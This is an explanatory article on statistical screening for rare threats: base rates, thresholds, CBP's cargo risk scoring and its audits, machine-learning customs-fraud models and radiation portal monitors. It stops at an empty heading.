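# Automated decision support in national security screening: cargo inspection and emergency alarms

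## Screening for rare threats: alarms, thresholds and costs

Border agencies and emergency services check very large flows of goods, vehicles and sensor readings for a few dangerous things, such as a nuclear device in a shipping container, explosives in air freight or a pathogen in the air of a city. No agency has the staff to look closely at everything, so software, usually called decision support, scores, ranks or flags the cases, and an official formally decides what to do about each one.

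About 12 million shipping containers arrive at American seaports each year, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scans all of them for radiation. It identifies about 5% as high risk and images those with X-rays or gamma rays, then opens a container if the image looks dangerous or does not match the manifest, the carrier's list of the cargo. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Supply Chain Security* in 2012, it knew of no case in which anyone had used a cargo container to carry a weapon of mass destruction.

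Everyday ideas about accuracy are misleading when threats are rare. A detector can correctly pass 98% of harmless cargo and still raise alarms that are almost all false, and an agency can run it for years without learning whether it would catch a real threat.

### From data to decision

Most of these systems follow the same sequence. Data about an item arrive in advance, or a sensor takes a reading as the item goes by. Software turns the data into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and the item goes to secondary inspection, a slower and closer examination. An official then decides whether the alarm points to a threat or to something harmless, a step called adjudication. The official can usually dismiss an alarm or flag an item that didn't trigger one, but people tend to follow automated advice, or rely on the absence of an alarm, when other evidence should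 prevail (automation bias).

The data on sea cargo are mostly paperwork, which carriers must generally send to CBP 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Radiation portal monitors add a count of gamma rays. *Detection of Radioactive Material Entering National Ports* (2010) describes how a driver takes a container through the portal at 4 to 5 miles an hour, in a pass lasting about 20 seconds, and how the container goes for further inspection if the total count exceeds a preset threshold.

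*Detection at State Borders of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*, issued by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2023, describes what the officer does next. The officer first confirms the alarm, perhaps by measuring again, and checks that the radiation is not a hazard to people nearby. The officer then identifies the radioactive material and compares it with the shipping documents before releasing the item, calling for expert help or declaring a nuclear security event.

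This sequence involves both screening and triage, which look alike. Screening checks every item, as the radiation portals do. Triage ranks items by urgency or risk so that limited effort goes to the highest-ranked ones, as CBP does when it chooses 5% of containers for imaging. Official usage can obscure this distinction. GAO notes that CBP calls its automated risk scoring "screening" and reserves "scanning" for the machines that examine the container itself.

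### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Any system that either raises an alarm or does not has four possible outcomes.

| | The item contains a threat | The item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive | False positive |
| **No alarm** | False negative (a missed threat) | True negative |

The true positive rate is the share of real threats that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Each rate is calculated from one column of the table, so neither depends on how common threats are. The positive predictive value, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged items that really are threats. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all screened items that contain a threat, so a true positive rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of alarms are real.

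Estimating the true positive rate requires known threats. CBP had never found a true security threat in a container, so its analysts used proxy positives, non-threat cases that they treated as threats in testing.

False positives come in two kinds, and an agency's options differ for each. A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause. Fertiliser, ceramics and building materials all contain natural radioactivity, and *Data-based Considerations in Portal Radiation Monitoring of Cargo Vehicles*, a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also lists kitty litter. A statistical false alarm comes from random variation in the background count, which differs from one pass to the next even when nothing changes. If a portal records 10,000 background counts per pass on average, the standard deviation is about 100, and the count will exceed a threshold of 10,300 by chance on roughly 0.13%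 of passes. That is more than 13,000 alarms in ten million passes.

Agencies define "false alarm" differently. The IAEA uses the term for alarms not caused by radioactive material, including those caused by equipment faults, and calls alarms set off by legal or exempt radioactive material "innocent alarms". GAO's "false alarm rate" is the false positive rate, whatever the cause.

### Ten million containers

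To see the effect of a low base rate, suppose that ten million containers pass through a country's ports in a year and ten of them hold a threat, a base rate of one in a million. Suppose also that the screening system has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

The system flags 9 of the 10 threats. It also flags 2% of the 9,999,990 harmless containers, or about 200,000. The positive predictive value is therefore 9 in about 200,000, or one real threat for every 22,000 alarms. An officer who clears 50 alarms each working day would, on average, wait well over a year for a real threat.

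The same arithmetic holds for any test. A committee of the US National Academies applied it to lie detectors in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee imagined a test that catches half of all deceptive people. Among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are deceptive. When the same test is given to employees of whom one in 1,000 is a serious security risk, the figure drops to 0.4%. The committee compared how accuracy, threshold and base rate affect the number of false positives per true positive, and found that the base rate mattered most by far. It cautioned that its exact figures rested on a simplified model, but expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

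Agencies respond by adding a second stage. Suppose that all 200,000 flagged containers go through a slower scan with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, this scan flags 8.1 of the 9 threats and about 2,000 of the 200,000 false positives, so roughly one alarm in 250 is now real. The second stage cuts the number of alarms to investigate by about 99%, but it misses an average of 0.9 threats that the quick scan had caught.

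Multiplying the rates in this way is valid only if the errors of the two scans are independent, which means that a harmless container that set off the quick scan is no more likely than any other harmless container to set off the slow one. Medical statisticians often make the same assumption about pairs of diagnostic tests. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that the assumption simplifies the mathematics and that manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another.

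Independence can fail with cargo because tiles radioactive enough to set off one gamma detector will probably set off the next. In the worst case, every harmless container that would fail the slow scan also fails the quick one. One per cent of the ten million containers, or 100,000, would then remain as false positives, fifty times the number that independence predicts. Measuring again removes most statistical false alarms, because random fluctuations rarely recur, but a nuisance alarm comes back every time. Clearing it takes a different kind of measurement, such as one that identifies the radioactive material.

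Correlation between the two scans' results on real threats matters little in this arrangement, because both scans flag between 8 and 9 of the threats whatever the correlation. It matters more if an agency rescans items that the quick scan cleared, hoping to find missed threats. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests agree more often than they would by chance, the second has a lower true positive rate among items the first has cleared.

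A second look can also add false positives. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* gives the example of a screening test for colorectal cancer that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9.9% of healthy people. If errors were independent, repeating the test and acting on either positive result would raise detection to 99% but nearly double the false positive rate, to 18.9%. Where nobody has measured the correlation between the two tests' errors, the review recommends trying a range of values. For the container example, that means planning for between 2,000 and 100,000 needless inspections.

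### Moving the threshold

The rates of 90% and 2% apply to only one setting of the detector's threshold. Harmless items and threats have overlapping ranges of scores, so a lower threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless items, and a higher one does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve represents one threshold, and a better detector has a curve that passes closer to the upper left corner.

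The curve is based on invented numbers. It assumes that the scores of harmless containers and of threats follow bell curves of equal width, with peaks about 3.3 standard deviations apart. That separation produces the example's 90% and 2%, and moving the threshold produces the other rows.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | False positives in 10 million | Threats found out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
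| 0.1% | 60% | 10,000 | 6 |
| 2% | 90% | 200,000 | 9 |
| 16% | 99% | 1.6 million | 9.9 |

The last 0.9 of a threat costs 1.4 million extra alarms.

In the field, an agency can measure false positives but not detection, because nearly everything it screens is harmless. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) uses the ROC curve to show why this is a problem for a scanner that searches air freight for explosives. Changing a setting that alters the threshold moves the system along its curve, while the curve itself changes shape if parcels in the field look different from those in the laboratory. In both cases, staff see only a change in the false positive rate.

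Under the bell-curve model, two different changes could equally well explain a rise in false positives from 2% to 6%. If the threshold has slipped by half a standard deviation, detection has also improved, from 90% to 96%. If harmless goods now score half a standard deviation higher, detection is still 90% and only false alarms have tripled. In the first case, staff can use an earlier laboratory measurement of the curve to infer detection from the false positive rate, but in the second they need new data on the background first.

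The background can even change with each item. A truck shields a portal monitor from some of the natural radiation around it, so the count falls as the vehicle enters. The Pacific Northwest paper lists this suppression among the factors engineers must consider when they set alarm thresholds.

Detection is also hard to measure directly. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees air cargo security, cannot use live explosives in a working cargo facility. During its field assessment of the scanner in 2020 and 2021, it relied on a manufacturer's kit for testing image quality. GAO found that TSA had not validated the kit as a substitute for measuring detection.

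### What the threshold should be

The ROC curve shows which combinations of error rates are available, and choosing among them requires judging what each error costs. The standard rule for this choice comes from decision theory. Elkan (2001) derives it for software that sorts cases into two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

Let p be the probability that a particular container holds a threat, given everything the agency knows about it. Let C be the cost of a needless inspection and L the loss from a missed threat, and assume that inspection always finds the threat. Inspecting wastes C if the container is harmless, so the expected cost of inspecting is (1 − p) × C. Releasing the container loses L if it holds a threat, so the expected cost of releasing is p × L. Inspection is the cheaper choice when

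(1 − p) × C < p × L, which rearranges to **p > C / (C + L)**.

With C at $1,000 and L at $100 billion, the cut-off is 1 in 100 million, so it can be right to inspect a container that is almost certainly harmless.

Two refinements hardly change this figure. Elkan warns against measuring different entries in a cost table from different baselines, and an inspection takes the same staff time whether or not it finds anything. Charging C in both cases makes the cut-off C/L, which for these values is the same to seven decimal places. If inspectors find only half of the threats in what they inspect, the cut-off roughly doubles, to 1 in 50 million.

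If the base rate is one in a million, as in the worked example, the probability that a container holds a threat is 100 times the cut-off before any scan. Releasing the container carries an expected loss of $100,000, against $1,000 for an inspection. The quick scan misses 10% of threats and clears 98% of harmless containers, so a clear result cuts the probability by a factor of about ten, to about 1 in 10 million, which is still above the cut-off. The rule therefore requires inspecting all ten million containers, at a cost of $10 billion a year.

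Now suppose the base rate is 1 in 10 billion. The probability that a typical container holds a threat is then a hundredth of the cut-off, so inspecting it makes sense only with evidence that is about 100 times more common among threats than among harmless containers. Statisticians call this multiple the likelihood ratio. An alarm from the quick scan has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 2%, or 45, which is not enough. If the two scans' errors are independent, alarms from both have a combined likelihood ratio of 4,050, which is more than enough.

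Two officials can therefore agree on the detector, C and L and still choose opposite policies, because they can disagree about how often attempts occur. At ten million containers a year, the dividing line of 1 in 100 million is one attempt per decade, and nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower. The National Research Council observed that base rates are never known in any kind of screening, although analysts can put rough bounds on them.

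Finding no threats in past inspections only loosely limits how common threats could be among containers. Even if 100 million thorough inspections found none, a rate of up to about 3 in 100 million would still be statistically plausible. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scanned 4.13% of the 13.4 million containers that arrived in fiscal year 2011, or about 550,000. At that pace, 100 million inspections would take about 180 years.

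The loss L is also uncertain, but over a narrower range. A 2003 estimate put the damage from a nuclear detonation in a port at $55 billion to $220 billion. Matthew Wallin, writing for the American Security Project, cites a 2006 RAND Corporation scenario for Los Angeles and Long Beach with initial costs of $1 trillion. Across these estimates, the cut-off ranges from 1 in 55 million to 1 in a billion, a factor of 18, whereas the two base rates above differ by a factor of 10,000. A published cost-benefit study of a detector has to assume a base rate or calculate how high it must be for the detector's benefits to exceed its costs.

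The base rate may also not be fixed, because smugglers and terrorists react to inspection. The National Research Council accepted that a lenient threshold that would catch few spies might still deter some people from trying, particularly if outsiders didn't know where it was set. Stricter checks can also push attackers to other routes. CBO said trucks, private yachts and aircraft would become more attractive if the United States imaged many more containers. The simple rule counts neither deterrence, which raises the value of screening, nor displacement, which lowers it.

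### When capacity sets the threshold

Operations researchers have tried to account for errors, money and delay together. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy*, Young, Li and colleagues (2015) treat a port as a series of sensor stations and search for the station order and sensor thresholds that best balance total cost against the time a container spends in the system. The total cost includes the expected cost of misclassifying a container, so the calculation again needs a base rate. They demonstrate the method on a theoretical port.

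In practice, the number of inspectors and machines often determines the threshold. An agency that can inspect 50,000 containers out of ten million must set its threshold so that only 0.5% raise an alarm. In the bell-curve model, this limits detection to about 78%, whatever values the agency assigns to C and L.

Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2011), in *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports*, used a month of movement records for more than 900,000 containers at two of the world's largest terminals to simulate inspection queues. They tested the procedure the United States then used abroad, in which customs officers pulled high-risk containers from the stacks and scanned them with a sensitive but slow X-ray machine. The existing equipment could handle at most 5% of US-bound traffic at the smaller port and 1.5% at the larger.

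Bakshi and colleagues found that a two-stage design could cover all traffic by scanning every container with a fast drive-through scanner at the gate and sending only those that fail to the slower machine. The trade-off is that the gate scanners are less sensitive. Expanding the slow procedure to every container would have required 20 times the scanning capacity at one port and 67 times at the other, at roughly ten times the cost per container of the two-stage design.

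## The US Automated Targeting System for sea cargo

CBP chooses which containers to image mainly by using the Automated Targeting System (ATS), which gives every US-bound sea shipment a risk score before loading. Customs officials originally designed ATS to find narcotics and added rules aimed at terrorism in August 2002. *Homeland Security* (Stana, 2004), testimony for GAO, describes an "implement and amend" approach in which officials started using the rules immediately after the attacks of September 2001 and expected to correct them later. To correct them, CBP needed to know how well they worked, which was much harder than writing them.

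### From paperwork to points

The score depends on documents that traders supply. At first ATS relied heavily on the manifest. Terrorism experts, traders and CBP inspectors told GAO that manifests were among the least reliable sources for targeting, and shippers could revise them for up to 60 days after a container arrived. In January 2009 CBP began to collect more data under its "10+2" rule. Importers supply ten items, such as the country of origin, 24 hours before loading. Carriers supply the other two, a stow plan that shows where each container sits on the ship and status messages that record the container's movements. GAO found that CBP did not fully build the new data into its scoring until early 2011.

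ATS checks the data against a list of rules that CBP calls the maritime national security weight set. Each rule tests for one risk factor and, if the factor is present, adds a fixed number of points, called its weight, to the shipment's score. GAO's examples include rules that check whether a company in the supply chain matches a known terrorist or past offender, and rules that check for missing information, such as a required address. Some rules cover general patterns, while others are based on specific intelligence and can change quickly. The total is the shipment's risk score, which CBP classifies as low, medium or high.

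The actual weights are secret. In the invented example below, scores under 60 are low, 60 to 99 are medium, and 100 or more are high.

| Rule | Weight | Factor present? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company in the supply chain has a past customs violation | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| A required address is missing | 25 | Yes | 25 |
| The shipment comes from a country that CBP ranks as higher risk | 15 | Yes | 15 |
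| The details match a current intelligence report | 80 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **80 (medium)** |

If the importer supplies the missing address, the score drops to 55 and the shipment becomes low risk. If an intelligence report matching the shipment then arrives, the score rises to 135, which is high risk.

A score of 80 is a sum of points, not a probability. The sum ranks shipments correctly only if each factor's weight is proportional to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and the factors occur independently of one another. Adding the points is then the same as multiplying the likelihood ratios. CBP cannot calculate such weights for weapons of mass destruction because it has no known cases in which to count the factors. Instead, it relies on intelligence and the judgement of its officers, who meet at "rules conferences" before a major update.

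### What officers do with the score

CBP's targeting officers, or targeters, work at American ports, some foreign ports and a national centre. The band determines the minimum a targeter at an American port must do.

| Band | Required action | What the officer may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Select the shipment for examination anyway |
| Medium | Review the shipment's data | Select it for examination or let it proceed |
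| High | Review the data and hold the shipment for examination | Release it if further research resolves the risk |

CBP policy allows waivers for high-risk shipments but tells officers to use them sparingly and only for reasons they can state.

GAO visited six targeting units, which together covered 15 ports and about 60% of the country's sea shipments. Targeters at all six said they treated the score as a starting point and based their decisions on further research. They searched the web, looked up companies in a commercial records database and checked visa records. They could find that a medium score came from a clerical error, or select a low-risk shipment because it resembled a recent seizure. Five of the six units ran searches to make sure someone reviewed every shipment, whatever its score.

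The targeters were generally satisfied with ATS, and some said the scores helped them balance their workload. However, targeters at one unit worried that further automation would make less use of their knowledge of the cargo arriving at their port.

In fiscal year 2008, after an update to its rules, the software classified fewer shipments as high risk, so fewer examinations were mandatory. Officers did not choose enough additional shipments at their own discretion to make up the difference, and CBP missed its target for the share of containers scanned.

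### Testing without a known threat

When Stana testified in 2004, CBP had not submitted ATS to an adequate outside review or tested it with a simulated attack. The only two known trials came from ABC News, which shipped depleted uranium to the United States in containers in 2002 and 2003 without telling CBP. CBP selected both containers for inspection, but its officers saw nothing unusual in the gamma-ray images and did not open them. The selection step therefore worked both times, but two containers are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

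CBP then hired consultants to review the system. In their 2005 report, the consultants praised the targeting team but did not evaluate ATS's overall effectiveness, because CBP lacked the systems to do so. GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006) found that CBP still had no performance measures and could not compare the results of random inspections with those of inspections prompted by ATS. CBP officials pointed out that, because attacks may be very rare, an inspection that finds nothing does not prove a rule is faulty.

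In April 2006 a consulting firm gave CBP a way to measure ATS's performance using "proxy positives", shipments whose contents or circumstances resembled what the firm expected of a terrorist shipment in physical attributes, magnitude and intent. Analysts could then count how many ATS had rated high risk. GAO judged the method good enough to provide a baseline but warned CBP to interpret the results cautiously, because nobody could check whether the proxies resembled a real attack.

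Proxy positives (stand-ins for real threats) can show whether ATS finds them more often than random selection would, and whether a new version of the rules finds fewer of them than the old one. Neither result gives the true positive rate for a nuclear weapon, and the comparison between versions applies to real threats only if those threats trigger the same rules as the proxies.

This problem is clearest with rules based on specific terrorist intelligence. Such a rule might never match a proxy, in which case it could only add false positives to a proxy test. An agency that tuned its weights to do well on the test would reduce the rule's weight or delete it, even if it was the only rule that would catch an attack. By May 2007, CBP had also tested ATS on about 26,000 invented shipments. These tests can show whether a rule detects the pattern its designers had in mind, but not whether attackers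 will follow that pattern.

### Two wordings of one measure

GAO's 2012 audit describes CBP's performance measures in two incompatible ways. Its summary describes them as the percentages of high-risk shipments that do and do not contain a threat, the first of which is the positive predictive value. The body of the report describes them as the percentage of threat shipments that ATS rated high risk (the true positive rate) and the percentage of harmless shipments that it rated high risk (the false positive rate).

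CBP's results for summer 2011 to spring 2012 were 6.3% and 3.6%. Every high-risk shipment either contains a threat or does not, so under the summary's wording the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 9.9%, so the wording in the body must be correct. Of the shipments in which CBP found a potential threat, ATS had therefore rated 93.7% as medium or low risk.

Suppose CBP examines 500,000 shipments and finds a proxy threat in 1,000 of them. Applying the reported rates gives the following counts, which show how much the results can differ between the two wordings.

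| | Proxy threat found | None found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | 63 | 17,964 | 18,027 |
| **Medium or low risk** | 937 | 481,036 | 481,973 |
| **Total examined** | 1,000 | 499,000 | 500,000 |

The true positive rate is 63 out of 1,000, or 6.3%. The positive predictive value is 63 out of 18,027, or about 0.35%. A reader who relied on the summary would think that one in 16 high-risk shipments held a threat, but in this example about one in 290 did.

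The reported rates also suggest that ATS discriminates poorly. Among examined shipments, it gave a high score to those with a potential threat only 1.75 times as often as to those without one. This comparison is not entirely fair, because CBP examines high-risk shipments as a matter of policy but many of the others because an officer found something suspicious. The lower-risk shipments in the table are therefore not typical of all lower-risk cargo, and the 937 threats among them partly reflect the officers' skill.

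The larger gap is the cargo that nobody examined. Suppose the 500,000 shipments came from a total of ten million, and CBP examined every high-risk shipment and missed no threats in the shipments it examined. The other 9.5 million shipments would all have medium or low scores, and the number of threats among them would be unknown. Three possibilities fit the same inspection records.

| Threats in unexamined cargo | True positive rate for all cargo | False positive rate for all cargo | Likelihood ratio of a high score |
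|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 0.18% | 35 |
| 9,000 | 0.63% | 0.18% | 3.5 |
| 49,000 | 0.13% | 0.18% | 0.7 |

A high score is strong evidence of a threat in the first case, but in the last, a high-risk shipment is less likely to contain a threat than one picked at random. CBP's two measures would be 6.3% and 3.6% in all three cases. The positive predictive value would also stay at 0.35%, because it is calculated only from high-risk shipments, all of which CBP has examined in this example, and doesn't measure how many threats ATS missed.

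### An update chosen by workload

CBP had to make major revisions to the rules to include the 10+2 data. After a conference of targeters in February 2009, it designed five new versions of the weight set and narrowed the choice to two that used the new data and reflected current concerns about particular countries. It began using one of them in early 2011.

CBP had estimated how many shipments each version would rate as high risk, and therefore how many examinations its officers would have to carry out. But it could not show GAO evidence that the version it chose would find threats better than the other finalist or the version it replaced. Two sets of rules can flag the same number of shipments but catch very different numbers of threats.

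CBP planned to measure performance every quarter. Instead, it made its first assessment in summer 2012, 18 months after the new rules took effect, and divided the results into quarters afterwards. Officials said they had not consistently had staff for the work since the consultants' contract ended in July 2011. CBP had also set no targets, so nobody could say whether a true positive rate of 6.3% was low enough to require changes. Before it made this assessment, CBP had decided to hold a conference on the next update.

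The previous version had a true positive rate of about 20% from late fiscal year 2009 through fiscal year 2010, while the new version's rate was generally below 10%. GAO concluded that the two figures could not be meaningfully compared because CBP had calculated them by different methods.

GAO recommended that CBP test new versions against existing ones before adopting them, and that it set performance targets and check them regularly. CBP revised its procedures accordingly in May 2015. GAO reports that managers must now compare any proposed weight set with the current one, and must review the rules if performance misses its target for two quarters in a row. These changes fix the lapses of 2011 and 2012, but they do not supply real threats to measure against, so the value of comparing versions still depends on how CBP defines a threat. CBP had working groups revising that definition in 2012.

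### What inspection records leave out

The gap in CBP's measures is an example of what statisticians call selective labels. A label is the known outcome of a past case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". An agency learns the outcome only for cargo that it inspects, and it chooses which cargo to inspect based on its earlier judgements of risk.

The problem gets worse when software learns from these records. Suppose a model is trained on past inspections, most of which involved importers already under suspicion. It learns to recognise those importers and recommends inspecting them again, and the results become its next training data. If a new importer starts smuggling and the model gives it a low score, nobody opens its containers. The training data then contain no sign of the error, and the model's measured accuracy may even improve.

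People write the rules in ATS, but the same problem arises if CBP adjusts weights based on its inspection results. Some customs services now train models directly on such results. Slides in the 2025 customs papers of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, describe cargo models trained on past cases of cargo selected for inspection.

The standard remedy is to inspect some cargo at random, whatever its score. Every shipment then has a known chance of selection, so the sample gives an unbiased picture of all cargo, including shipments the software rated low-risk. Random inspection may also catch a few threats that the software missed. In 2004 GAO found flaws in the method of CBP's existing random programme and recommended one that officers could not waive. By 2012 GAO judged the sampling statistically valid. CBP had also begun recording examination findings in ATS in 2008, which made it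 possible to compare random and targeted inspections.

Random samples are unbiased, but small ones are imprecise when threats are rare. CBP planned to examine 30,000 randomly selected shipments in fiscal year 2006. If one shipment in 1,000 contained a proxy threat, the sample would turn up about 30. With a true positive rate of 6.3%, ATS would have rated about two of them as high risk. Two out of 30 is compatible with a true positive rate from about 1% to 22%, so CBP would need to combine several years of samples for a useful estimate. If a threat were present in only one shipment in a million, a year's sample would have about a 3% chance of including one.

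### DATE: ranking shipments by likely fraud

Customs fraud is a better subject for experiments than terrorism because it is common enough to measure. Some countries also inspect nearly everything they import, so researchers know the outcome even for shipments that a model would have let through. They can withhold those outcomes from the model, simulate a low inspection rate and check which frauds the model missed.

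In *DATE* (2020), Kim, Tsai and colleagues worked with the World Customs Organization and the Nigeria Customs Service on a model that ranks imports by likely fraud. The usual fraud is undervaluation, in which importers declare a low price to reduce the duty. The data covered 1.9 million Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017, when the inspection rate was close to 100%. The data excluded undeclared smuggling and declarations that covered several kinds of goods.

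DATE works in three stages:

1. A set of 100 decision trees sorts each declaration by features such as weight, price per kilogram and the ratio of tax to value. The path through each tree amounts to a short rule, such as "weight over 100 kg and quantity over 5", so every declaration matches 100 rules.
2. A neural network represents each rule as a list of 16 numbers. It then calculates how much each rule should count for this particular importer and type of goods, a technique called attention.
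3. The network produces two predictions: the probability of fraud and the extra tax that an inspection would raise.

The rules that receive the most attention also serve as an explanation for the inspector. During training, the model minimises a combined error, L = L_fraud + α × L_revenue, plus a penalty that discourages overfitting. The researchers set α, the weight on errors in predicted revenue, to 10.

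The researchers trained the model on data from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on 2017, when 2.24% of declarations were fraudulent. The table gives the results when customs inspects only the top-ranked 1% of declarations.

| Ranking method | Inspected items that were fraudulent | Share of all fraud found | Share of recoverable revenue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value first | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
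| Decision trees alone | 90.0% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| DATE, ranked by probability of fraud | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| DATE, ranked by predicted revenue | 82.3% | 36.6% | 49.3% |

No single ranking achieved both the 92.7% and the 49.3% that appear together in the paper's abstract. DATE finds nearly the same number of frauds as ordinary decision trees, so its advantage over them is mostly in revenue.

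A flaw in the data makes the results harder to trust. For fraudulent shipments, the researchers could obtain only the values that customs had corrected after inspection, which the model would not have in real use. These values were higher than the ones importers had declared. As a check, the researchers multiplied the values and taxes of the fraudulent shipments by about 0.6, and the model performed about as well. However, this left the ratio of tax to value unchanged, and that ratio is one of the model's inputs, so the check cannot rule out that the model was detecting traces of the correction.

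Live use would avoid this flaw. The researchers planned a three-step trial at two Nigerian ports. They would first compare predictions with inspection results afterwards, then show officers the predictions in advance, and finally reduce the number of inspections. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported that the pilot, which began in March 2020, detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. This is nearly the same ratio as in the earlier test, where 92.7% of selected items were fraudulent against 2.24% overall, so the figure may not be independent evidence.

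Machine learning does not always beat simple sorting by as much as DATE did. *When Does Machine Learning Beat Value Sorting?* (Li, 2026) compared the two on commercial shipments at risk of delay, assuming staff could review 10% of them. Ranking shipments by predicted delay multiplied by value did 10.1 percentage points better than sorting by value alone in one dataset, but 5.5 and 4.9 points worse in two others. It did better only where the model could partly predict how long delays would last. A customs agency would need to run the same comparison on its own cargo and at its own inspection rate.

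### Inspecting some cargo to learn

DATE's first test avoided selective labels because customs had inspected nearly every shipment in the training data. An agency that adopted the model to inspect fewer shipments would lose that advantage. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) simulated the effects of this change in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*.

The simulation used several years of records from three African countries, labelled M, N and T, where nearly all shipments were inspected. It started with one month of training data and full inspection, then cut the inspection rate by ten percentage points a week until the rate reached 10%. Each week the model selected shipments to inspect, received the true outcomes for those shipments only, and retrained.

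One strategy, known as exploitation, inspected only the shipments that DATE ranked as most suspicious. The other chose 90% of its inspections that way and the remaining 10% at random, a form of exploration. Because customs inspected a tenth of imports, the random inspections covered only 1% of imports. The table shows the extra revenue found with each strategy in the last 13 weeks, as a share of the maximum possible from the same number of inspections.

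| Country | Imports | Fraud rate | DATE alone | DATE with 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.64% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.12% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.16% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In countries M and N, the gains from random inspections roughly offset the losses. In country T, DATE's performance collapsed without them. Trade there had changed quickly, and for one category of goods the main country of origin had switched within two years. Without random inspections, DATE kept selecting the same importers, choosing about 411,000 items from only 1,392 importers over the whole simulation. With random inspections added, its own selections covered 7,944 importers.

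DATE did better with random inspections than without them on the items that only one of the two versions listed as suspicious. Of the items that only the version with random inspections selected, 36.4% were fraudulent, compared with 5.9% of those that only the version without them selected. The country's average was 8.16%, so on these items the version without random inspections did worse than a random choice from all imports would have done.

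For example, one importer made 59 shipments between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated customs service inspected none of them. After an exploratory inspection caught a fraud, the model retrained and caught later frauds by the same importer. The exploitation-only strategy never caught that importer. The researchers found that the mixed strategy had inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of scattered fraud, while the exploitation-only strategy had inspected only 74 of them.

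Kim and colleagues also tried to improve how exploratory inspections are chosen. Their method favours items that would change the model most and that differ from one another. It gives extra weight to high predicted revenue and to uncertainty, which it scores as 1 − 1.8 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of fraud. The score is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when p is 0 or 1. A variant switches to random selection if the model's recent results are poor, partly to counter importers who have worked out which items the model tends to flag.

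These refinements helped a great deal when exploration was the only strategy. In country T, the uncertainty method alone found 49.5% of the achievable revenue, compared with 11.1% for random selection. But when DATE chose the other 90% of inspections, the gain almost disappeared: the uncertainty method reached 57.6% and random selection 56.7%. The researchers advise customs services to start with simple random inspections, which need no extra computing.

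In a test at week 120, the best share of inspections to devote to exploration was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. An agency cannot easily tell in advance which country it resembles. Korea's Institute for Basic Science, which is behind the project, describes later work that adjusts the share according to the model's recent performance and how much the data have changed.

Exploration works for fraud because even a small random sample contains some. Country T imported about 16,000 items a week, so a random 1% inspection would cover about 160 items, roughly nine of them fraudulent at the rate the researchers found among explored items. If one container in a million hid a weapon, randomly inspecting 1% of ten million containers a year would find one about every ten years. Random inspection can therefore keep a fraud model up to date and measure how well ATS finds ordinary contraband, but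 it cannot provide enough examples to train or test a model on weapons of mass destruction.

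## Radiation portal monitors and the reduction of nuisance alarms

Risk scoring selects a small share of cargo for imaging, but radiation portal monitors measure nearly everything that passes through a port. In October 2020 CBP had 1,250 of these systems at seaports, land crossings, airports and mail facilities, according to DHS OIG (2022), a report by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general. The monitors check containers even when their paperwork looks harmless, but measuring so much traffic produces many alarms. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) puts annual traffic at more than 20 million cargo containers and 100 million vehicles, and nuisance alarms at hundreds of thousands a year.

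CBP and the national laboratories have spent years trying to reduce nuisance alarms without missing more threats. They can't count missed threats, so the evidence that alarms have fallen is much stronger than the evidence that detection has not worsened.

### What the panels measure

A portal monitor counts the gamma rays and neutrons that reach panels on either side of the lane. It gives off no radiation of its own. The gamma panels are large slabs of plastic scintillator, a material that produces a flash of light when a gamma ray strikes it. Light sensors turn each flash into an electrical pulse, which the electronics count.

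Plastic is cheap and easy to maintain, so agencies can afford panels big enough to register a small rise in radiation within seconds. However, it is poor at identifying the source. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the more energy a gamma ray leaves in the detector, the brighter the flash. In plastic, most gamma rays leave only part of their energy, and the amount varies. Even a material that emits at a single energy therefore produces flashes with a wide range of brightness, which overlaps with the ranges from other materials. Some other detectors show the energies as sharp peaks, but DHS cancelled its first attempt to replace the plastic monitors with them.

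Tile and granite set off portal monitors because they contain uranium and thorium, as do many fertilisers because they contain radioactive potassium. One tile hardly registers, but a container can hold several tons of them. *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*, a 2003 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory paper by Geelhood, Ely and colleagues, points out that cars rarely carry enough cargo to cause this kind of alarm, so the mix of alarms depends on the port and its traffic. Natural radioactivity in cargo produces no useful neutron signal, so neutron alarms are rarer and more serious.

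### From background to alarm

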